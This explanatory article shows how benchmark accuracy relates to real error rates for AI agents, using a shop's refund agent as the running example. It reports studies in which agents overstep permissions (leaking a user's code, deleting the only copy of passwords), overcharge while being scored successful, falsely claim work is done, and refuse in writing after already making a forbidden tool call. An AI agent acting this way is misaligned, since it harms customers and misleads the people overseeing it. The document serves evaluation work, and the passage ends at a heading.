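# From benchmark accuracy to acceptable error rates for AI agents

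## What an accuracy score counts and what an agent's error rate counts

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are programs that let it search a database, edit a record, send a message or pay out money. Developers usually describe how good a model is by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Anyone who puts an agent to work needs a different number, the rate at which the agent does something wrong, and has to decide how high that rate may be. Both numbers are percentages and both concern mistakes, but subtracting the benchmark score from 100 does not give the agent's error rate.

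Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests, and the model behind the agent scores 97% on a question-answering benchmark. Should the shop let the agent issue refunds without anyone approving them?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a contact-centre agent that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgment. A company that sets such a limit has accepted some rate of wrong refunds below it, even if nobody there has calculated that rate.

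### Responses, actions and tasks

A response is one answer a model gives to one prompt. A benchmark score normally reports only per-response accuracy, the share of test prompts that the model answers correctly. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes the usual metric as "the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items". The agency also separates accuracy on the questions in the test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators can only estimate the second, and the estimate has a wider margin of error.

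Kelly and colleagues gave each model every prompt six times, in a single turn and without tools, and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. That makes 3,264 responses per model, so a model scoring 97% gets about 98 wrong. It might miscount the coffee mugs in a picture or misread the colours of a neon sign, but none of these errors moved money or changed a record.

An action is one call an agent makes to a tool, such as reading a record, running a command or sending a payment. The action-level failure rate is the share of actions that are wrong or unauthorised. Some tools only fetch information and others change something, a difference that matters for refunds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, gave the agent in its simulated shop fifteen tools, seven of which could alter the shop's database.

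Measuring an agent's error rate also requires deciding how to recognise a wrong action. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of assistant agents, includes an error rate per tool call, calculated by searching the tools' replies for error keywords. It describes this rate as a lower bound because the search misses calls that run without an error but do the wrong thing. For example, the search would miss a refund to the wrong customer, because the payment system would process it and report no error.

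A task is a whole job given to an agent, and it usually takes many actions. In *τ-bench*, a task is an entire conversation with a simulated customer, including every tool call the agent makes. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. The task-level failure rate can be either the share of tasks that end in failure or the share that include a harmful action, so a figure for "task failures" is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

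### Wrong answers, failed tasks and harmful actions

People use the word "error" for several kinds of failure. One is a wrong answer, such as a model saying that a jacket bought 31 days ago is within a 30-day return period. The person who asked can still check that answer against a calendar.

A failed task is a job the agent leaves undone or does badly, such as when a customer is owed a refund and does not get it. Such failures are not always visible from the conversation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for when an agent reports that it has done the job but has not.

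A harmful action leaves somebody worse off, and an unauthorised action is one the agent had no permission to take. For example, a shop's agent might pay a customer who was owed nothing, or open the account of a customer who has not proved their identity.

An agent can fail a task without doing anything forbidden. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software for managing customer records, scores task failures and forbidden actions separately. In 2,640 trials of tasks with at least one explicit prohibition, agents failed 876. In 644 of those failures, the agent broke no prohibition but did not complete the job as required. In the other 232, it did something the task prohibited. The overall failure rate is about 33%, while the rate of forbidden behaviour is about 9%, and a shop worried about its money would want the 9% reported separately.

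An agent can also complete a task and do something harmful along the way. The automatic grading in *τ-bench* compares the final database with the expected one. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore violate the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still earn full marks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases, which they call "corrupt success", in conversations from the same benchmark. In one, the customer agreed to pay $69, the agent charged $209, and the benchmark scored the conversation as a success.

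In another of their cases, a customer with an ordinary membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up her profile, which showed the ordinary membership, but still transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The agent correctly left the database unchanged, so this too counted as a success. A colleague who trusted the note could have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

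Cao and colleagues found violations in 27% to 78% of the conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes, depending on the model. The models date from 2025, and the violations include false statements and ignored wishes as well as forbidden actions, so these figures are not rates of wrong payments. Still, they show that a task success rate is not the share of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

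Some benchmarks now publish both numbers. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) reports task success, which means the agent reached the goal, and "valid" task success, which also requires that no forbidden change took effect. If the agent requests a forbidden change and the system refuses it, the request is logged but not counted as a violation. A shop counting an agent's errors also has to decide how to treat blocked attempts. If its payment system rejects a refund larger than the original order, the shop loses nothing on that ticket. The attempt is still worth recording, because it would have cost money at a shop without that rule.

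A count of harmful actions doesn't measure their severity, which is how bad the consequences of a given error are, in money or on a stated scale. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures severity separately from frequency. One of its metrics is the share of tasks without a violation. Another covers only the tasks with a violation and weights the worst one in each at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The weights are a judgment call, and a shop might well consider a high-severity violation more than four times as bad as a low-severity one. For refunds, money is the more natural scale. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation when Rabanser and colleagues ran agents on *τ-bench*.

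### The refund agent

The shop's agent handles 1,000 tickets a day. Each ticket is one customer's request and counts as one task. On every ticket the agent takes ten actions: seven look-ups (the order, the delivery record, the returns policy and so on), two changes to records, and one payment. Real tickets would vary more than this, and some would end without a payment, but ten actions is a realistic number. The agents that Cao and colleagues examined made between 6.6 and 8.7 tool calls per task on average. In a day, the shop's agent makes 7,000 look-ups, 2,000 record changes and 1,000 payments, for a total of 10,000 actions.

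If we naively assume that 97% accuracy on benchmark questions means a 3% failure rate per action, the agent gets 300 actions wrong every day: 210 look-ups, 60 record changes and 30 payments. In each of those 30 payments, it pays the wrong person, pays the wrong amount, or pays when the shop owes nothing.

Those 30 wrong payments give quite different rates, depending on what one divides them by.

| Wrong payments counted per | Result |
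|---|---|
| Action of any kind | 30 in 10,000, or 0.3% |
| Payment | 30 in 1,000, or 3% |
| Task (ticket) | 30 in 1,000, or 3% |
| Day | 30 |
| Year | 10,950 |
| Customer with four tickets a year | 0.12 a year, or about one wrong payment for every eight such customers |

All six lines describe the same agent. It would be truthful for a supplier to advertise that 99.7% of the agent's actions involve no payment error, or for a newspaper to report that the shop makes nearly 11,000 wrong payments a year. The daily count also depends on how busy the shop is. With 100,000 tickets a day, the rate per payment would still be 3%, but the shop would make 3,000 wrong payments a day.

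An average over all actions can also mislead because most of the agent's actions are look-ups. Suppose a second agent makes no mistakes in look-ups or record changes but gets 3% of its payments wrong. Its action-level failure rate is 0.3%, a tenth of the first agent's, so it looks far safer, but it sends the same 30 wrong payments a day. A failure rate is therefore more useful when it covers only one kind of action.

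The error rate per action does not determine the error rate per task. The 300 wrong actions could all fall in 30 tickets, with all ten actions wrong in each, or they could be spread over 300 tickets, with one in each. The share of tickets with at least one wrong action is therefore between 3% and 30%, depending on how the errors are distributed across tickets.

Whether 30 wrong payments a day is too many depends on what a wrong payment costs and who sees it before it goes out. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. The shop is asking about an agent that works alone, so every wrong payment it attempts goes out.

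The figure of 30 rests on the crude assumption that a model gets refunds wrong exactly as often as it gets test questions wrong, and that a payment is exactly as hard to get right as a look-up. Later sections test and correct this assumption, starting with the step from answers to actions, while keeping the shop's 1,000 tickets and ten actions fixed.

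## Why accuracy on answers does not predict errors in action

Inferring that a model will get 3% of actions wrong because it gets 97% of answers right requires four assumptions. The test questions must resemble the work the agent will do. Errors must be about equally serious, or counting them is a poor guide to damage. The model must behave the same way when a request is repeated or reworded. It must also be as good at staying within its permissions as it is at the job. Studies published in 2026 bear on all four assumptions, and none of the assumptions holds well enough for the shop to rely on it.

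### Test questions and real tickets

Benchmark designers want questions that separate good models from bad ones, so they tend to throw out the ones every model gets right. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, each given four attempts, got it wrong at least once, and they filtered the reworded versions in a similar way. People answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, so the questions are easy for people, but they were chosen because models sometimes get them wrong. A shop's tickets aren't filtered this way and most are routine, so a model that gets 3% of the selected questions wrong might do better on the tickets.

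The refund agent's error rate may also be lower because it mostly reads text, while about 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction in a picture. If that share held for a model scoring 97%, it would get at most just under 2% of the 228 text-only questions wrong. At that rate, the shop would make about 19 wrong payments a day instead of 30.

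Other differences suggest a higher error rate. Kelly and colleagues planned a category of questions about dates and calendars, but none passed the quality checks. The 97% therefore includes no dedicated test of the calculation that decides whether a jacket was returned within 30 days. The questions also contain everything needed to answer them, while customers often leave out details such as order numbers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, describes an experiment in which, when a request left out something the tool needed, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. That experiment dates from 2024 and newer models may do this less, but a test that contains only complete questions cannot detect it.

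Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors, including incorrect expected results, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly. An error rate calculated by subtracting the original score from 100 would therefore have counted some of the benchmark's mistakes as the agents' mistakes.

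So the shop's true rate could be lower or higher than 3%, and the score alone gives no way to tell which.

### Errors of unequal weight

A wrong answer on a benchmark loses one mark, whatever it is about. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both get 80% of their tasks right. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes someone a few seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Their accuracy is the same, but anyone would prefer the first. Similarly, a refund agent that occasionally repays the postage twice is a smaller problem than one that sends refunds to strangers just as often.

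Models do not necessarily take more care when more is at stake, so serious errors may be about as common as trivial ones. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether an action the user had not authorised did direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Of the four models tested, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when harm was possible.

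Rabanser and colleagues found that most violations in their data were of low or moderate severity. That is mildly reassuring, but severity probably depends a lot on what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can send money has more ways to make a serious mistake than one that can only look up flights.

### The same request, asked again

The shop's agent will handle the same kinds of request thousands of times, so it matters whether a model that gets something right once will get it right again. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that changed, for example, the names or the layout. Their strictest measure extends pass^k, the probability of succeeding in all of k runs, to whole families. To pass, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 times in total. The five best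 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on this measure. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%, and the worst of the 18 reached 19%.

Some of this drop occurs because a model has 16 chances to fail instead of one. Still, models with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

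Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some runs. If the agent always mishandled orders that arrived in two parcels, the shop's staff could notice the pattern and take over those tickets, but they would have no such pattern to use if it mishandled a random 3% of all tickets.

Even the steady errors can be hard to find. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A shop that tested its agent on one example of each type of ticket could easily miss the version the agent gets wrong.

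All of this concerns answers to questions, but Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied consistency in agents that use tools. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used a subset of 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and work with files. They also used the 26 sound airline tasks from *τ-bench*, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times.

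The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used all these results to calculate twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
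| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks involve no broken rule, and how severe the violations are in the rest |

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metric for consistent outcomes to separate reliability from accuracy. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in three of the five scores only 0.04. In their refund example, the agent approves a request three times and refuses the identical request twice, so two customers with the same claim could get opposite answers.

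The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. Suppose the shop's agent breaks a rule on 3% of tickets by making a wrong payment, each with the maximum severity of 1. Its safety score would be 1 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.97. Including that in the average would, if anything, make the agent look better. The group reports safety separately and recommends treating any decline in it as a hard constraint.

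The main finding was that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. No model consistently got the same outcome when it repeated a task, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

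Below 100% accuracy, two agents with the same score can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Greater capability would make this difference disappear if it led to perfect accuracy, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

The study is limited to two benchmarks, one of which has only 26 tasks, and it runs each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics and weights is also subjective. Where a model allowed it, the group turned off the random sampling that normally varies its output, so the same agents could be less consistent in ordinary use. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore more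 useful to the shop than any particular score. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the dimensions in separate columns for each agent, so a buyer can check the ones that matter for a particular job.

### Doing the job and staying within permission

The remaining premise is that more competent agents are more restrained. If that were true, agents that completed more of their tasks would also take fewer unauthorized actions.

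Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure task completion and unauthorised actions separately. They developed its 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as completing it, and which actions are outside the user's permission. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing the user's sensitive code, which the user never authorised, and then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

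The test environment does not block the unauthorised action, but agents can always finish the job without it. The group ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software around a model), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3.

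Of the 6,327 completed runs, 1,209 (19.1%) included an unauthorised action, which is close to the rate across all runs. Across the 24 configurations, there was no correlation between how often an agent completed its tasks and how often it overstepped. This is limited evidence, because three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, leaving little variation in completion rates. Comparing two of those three models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, is more informative. They were at opposite ends of the range for unauthorised actions, so a shop choosing between them by completion rate would have missed the difference.

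Extra reasoning did not help either. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, although individual configurations moved in both directions. But more reasoning often helped a lot on Kelly and colleagues' simple questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, went from 63% to 81% on the measure that requires 16 correct answers. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that thinking longer helps models more with catching slips than with working out what the user has allowed. Agents that consulted the user before finishing did overstep less often.

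The 19.2% is not a forecast for a refund agent. Zhang and colleagues designed every task to include something that could push the agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, and such pressures would be less common in ordinary tickets. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on unauthorised actions in 97.

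Coding agents can also finish a job without staying within its limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four agent products on 500 harmless assignments, in about 7,500 runs. One assignment is to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files are rubbish, but another is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An agent that deletes everything removes the rubbish as requested but also destroys the passwords.

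The share of runs with such an overreach ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the model and, even more, on the product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which the researchers tested with its permission gate disabled. All four products completed between 70% and 75% of their tasks. OpenHands had the highest completion rate, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. A benchmark score usually describes a model alone, but this result shows that an agent's error rate also depends on the software around the model. If the shop kept the same model and changed the software, it could get a very different number of wrong payments.

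The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents overreached. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 of the scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. With GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code, the rate of overreach was 0.0% with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. The gap was only 2.6 percentage points in a broader set of scenarios that also varied in other ways, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the situation. Still, a test that states every limit can make an agent look safer than it will be with users who don't state them.

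These rates also depend on what counts as overreach. When a person rechecked 50 of the runs, about a quarter of those that the automatic rules had flagged were acceptable, all of them in one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark with 10,000 runs, uses a broader definition because rules written in advance miss changes in places where nobody thought to look. It counts any unrequested change to the files left in the workspace as overreach.

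An agent's written answer can even contradict its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models access to tools in regulated fields such as finance and medicine, and made requests the models should have refused. In some of the 17,420 runs, the model refused in its final message but had already made the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even under instructions to check that every action was authorised, or in about 5% of the runs that combined those instructions with a forbidden request. Under instructions that encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times and had already made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of its written refusals under the same instructions.

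Most of these requests were deliberate attempts to get around the models' safeguards, and stronger models have since replaced all six, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens with honest customers today. Still, anyone who graded only the written replies would have counted all 266 refusals as safe behaviour. A shop that audits its agent by reading only the chat could make the same mistake, for example when the agent tells a customer that a refund is impossible after already sending one.

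Cartagena and Teixeira also found that a model can avoid forbidden calls by rarely using its tools. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, far more than the other models, but it used no tools at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A refund agent has to use its tools, so these lower figures are more relevant to that kind of work.

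### What greater capability does improve

Capability is still relevant to safety. In the data from Rabanser and colleagues, recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, and each provider's most capable models followed them best. Someone replacing a 2024 model with a 2026 one could reasonably expect fewer wrong refunds.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found no link between completing tasks and staying within permission. One explanation is that the Princeton group compared models released up to two years apart, with large differences in ability, while Zhang and colleagues compared four recent models. Another is that the customer-service agents had a written policy, whereas the agents in AuthorizationBench often had to infer what the user would allow. Better models may be better at obeying stated rules without being much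 better at guessing unstated ones. Qu and colleagues found that a paragraph of explicit limits reduced overreach, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Either way, the shop has a good reason to write down its refund rules in full.

### What a benchmark score is still good for

A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that often misreads a simple returns policy in a test will probably misread it in a ticket too, so the shop can reject that model without building an agent around it. A high score only justifies testing the model further.

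Scores for particular skills can also help the shop decide which tickets the agent should handle. On the measure that requires 16 correct answers, the nine best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues scored 83% to 97% on text-only questions but 64% to 89% on questions with images. If customers send photographs as proof that goods arrived damaged, the shop has reason to leave those tickets to its staff at first.

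A benchmark is more useful the closer it is to the actual job, so a score on the customer-service tasks in *τ-bench* is a better starting point for the shop than a score on general questions. But *τ-bench* uses another company's rules, simulated customers and different software. To learn how often its own agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong person, the shop has to count wrong payments on its own tickets, using the software it plans to deploy. Until then, 3% per payment is a working assumption.

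## From the failure rate of one action to that of a whole task

When 3% of actions are wrong, anywhere from 3% to 30% of the shop's tickets contain at least one error, depending on how the errors are spread across tickets. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the errors are related, and the simplest is that they are independent.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose every action succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it. Two actions both succeed with probability p × p, and all n actions of a task succeed with probability p^n. With p = 0.97, all ten actions on a ticket succeed with probability 0.97^10, or about 0.737, so about 263 of the 1,000 daily tickets would contain a wrong action. That is close to the upper limit of 300 because independent errors seldom occur on the same ticket.

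The same rule can be used to calculate the acceptable failure rate of one action from that of the whole task. If at most a share F of tasks may fail, each of a task's n actions has to succeed with probability at least (1 − F)^(1/n). If at most 1% of tasks may fail, each action may fail about 0.1% of the time in a task of ten actions, and about 0.01% of the time in a task of a hundred.

Dividing the 1% by the number of actions gives almost the same answers, and it is safe even when errors are related, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the shop got the error rate of every action down to 0.1%, at most 1% of tickets would have an error.

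| Wrong actions | Tasks without an error, 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 5% | almost none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To get from 74% of tickets without an error to 99%, the refund agent would have to make thirty times fewer mistakes.

### The case against long tasks

People often use this arithmetic to argue that agents cannot work alone for long. No agent is perfect, so p is below 1, and p^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. They conclude that any agent, however good, will fail if the task is long enough.

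Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, makes this argument and calls the eventual collapse a mathematical certainty. The study tested nine models on artificial tasks of increasing length, with 10,664 runs in total. One task required the agent to follow a hidden chain, calling a tool at each link to find the next one. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 all succeeded every time on chains of two links. On chains of sixteen, they succeeded in 7%, 0% and 27% of runs, respectively. Across all tasks, a curve of the form p^n fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

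These are small or old models, and the results on the hidden chain do not look much like p^n. GPT-4o-mini never failed at four links but succeeded only 20% of the time at eight. If the failure rate per link were constant, 20% success at eight links would imply about 45% at four. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also hard to use. They start from an average success rate of 0.61 per step, which would give 2% over eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%.

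Still, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has made the same general observation as Mittal. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "p is below 1" to "long tasks are out of reach". An agent that gets 0.01% of its actions wrong still finishes 90% of thousand-action tasks without an error. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models complete about half of the tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If such a task takes 500 actions, a 50% success rate means that only about 0.14% of actions make it fail. Either these agents get far fewer than 3% of their actions wrong, or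 most of their mistakes don't make the task fail.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

Using p^n to predict task failures means assuming that errors are independent, that all actions are equally hard, that the agent never corrects a mistake, and that every mistake makes the task fail. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and some matter more than others.

Errors tend to cluster, which makes p^n too pessimistic. Suppose the agent gets 1% of actions wrong on 90% of the shop's tickets and 21% wrong on the other 10%, which are harder. The average is still 3%, but about 82% of tickets have no error, rather than 74%, because many of the errors fall on tickets that already have one.

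Errors also cluster within a ticket. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order, the next two look-ups will probably be wrong as well. If each original mistake causes two more, a 3% error rate means that only about 1% of actions are original mistakes, and roughly 90% of tickets are free of errors. A shop that wants to use p^n should therefore count how often an action is the first to go wrong on its ticket.

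Unequal difficulty has little effect on the share of tickets without an error, as long as the differences are between actions of the same ticket. If the agent gets 1% of look-ups, 5% of record changes and 13% of payments wrong, which again averages 3%, that share falls from 74% to 73%. But the number of wrong payments rises from 30 a day to 130.

For longer jobs, difficulty also grows unevenly with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

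Error correction changes the result most. If the agent notices and corrects a share r of its errors before they do any damage, the effective failure rate per action is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.97 and r = 0.8, this rate is 0.6%, and 94% of tickets end without an uncorrected error. To reach 99%, the agent would have to correct about 97% of its errors.

An average repair rate can hide the errors the shop cares about most. An agent can repeat a look-up, but it usually can't recover money it has sent. Suppose it repairs 90% of wrong look-ups, 80% of wrong record changes and none of the wrong payments. About 94% of tickets end without an uncorrected error, the same as when it repaired 80% of each kind of error. But all 30 wrong payments a day go uncorrected, compared with 6 at the even 80% rate.

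There is some evidence that agents correct too few of their errors. In Mittal's long runs, the first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the agent rarely recovered from it. The average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a sign that the risk of error rises during a run, but a constant risk could produce the same fall. If agents rarely recover, the share of runs that have already gone wrong grows with each step, and those runs keep scoring badly.

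Finally, many errors don't make the whole task fail. An agent that opens the wrong returns policy and then the right one has made a harmless mistake. In the shop's figures, an error rate of 3% per look-up means that 19% of tickets contain at least one wrong look-up. Only 3% of tickets end in a wrong payment, so the agent must reach the right payment on most of the tickets where it got a look-up wrong.

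An agent can also fail only part of a task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, split each of 396 tasks into weighted parts. In a task about a slow database program, for example, finding the cause counted for 0.25 of the score and a fix that cut the number of queries counted for 0.35. Ten openly available models averaged 0.90 on software tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. On document processing, the average fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, which suggests that task length alone does not cause failure.

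So compounding sets no fixed limit on the length of a task. Only errors that affect the result and that the agent leaves uncorrected compound, and their rate can be far below the rate of wrong actions. Each of the shop's tickets has only one payment, so the rate of wrong payments doesn't compound within a ticket and stays at 3% however many look-ups come before the payment.

### Two agents that are both right 90% of the time

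The same multiplication applies when an agent repeats one task many times. The metric pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, shows a difference that does not appear in an average.

An erratic agent that has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any ticket has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 0.43. A steady agent that always succeeds on 90% of ticket types and always fails on the rest has the same average, but its pass^8 is 0.90 because repeating a ticket never changes the outcome.

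The steady agent is easier to deploy, because staff can take over the 100 tickets a day that it fails on. A developer can also reproduce each failure, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. The erratic agent might fail on any of the 1,000 tickets, so staff would have to review all of them to catch the day's 100 failures.

This advantage depends on recognising the bad tenth in advance, which is not always easy. Random failures, on the other hand, can be reduced by voting. If the erratic agent only drafts a decision, the shop can have it draft three before any money goes out and take the majority, which would be right about 97% of the time. This wouldn't help with the steady agent, because all three drafts would make the same mistake.

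Real agents fall between the two. Khanal and colleagues cite an early *τ-bench* result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the simulated shop's tasks in a single run and on 25% in all eight runs. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of them. Most of the tasks it passed every time must have been ones it nearly always got right.

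METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows a similar pattern. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR's main measure converts these success rates into a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. To find it, METR times people with relevant expertise on the tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

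An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that take people 27 hours, and it usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon is therefore not the length of time the agent can run unattended. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a day of 1,000 tickets at the shop is a short task done 1,000 times rather than one very long task.

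A 50% success rate is too low to be useful for a refund agent. The shop wants to know how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate this length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This chance is called the hazard.

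With a constant hazard, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon, written T50, is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. A task of length t succeeds with probability 0.5^(t/T50), which is p^n with minutes in place of actions. The 99% horizon is therefore T50 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of it, and the 80% horizon about a third.

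The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is about a quarter, which is close enough to the model's prediction of a third, given the noise.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

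In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the hazard change. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

A falling hazard is bad for a shop with short tasks because, for a given 50% horizon, a lower k means less success on tasks much shorter than the horizon and more on tasks longer than it. The Weibull curve also put the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of what METR's type of curve gave, although the two fitted the data about equally well. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

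### Why a horizon curve cannot show how risk changes

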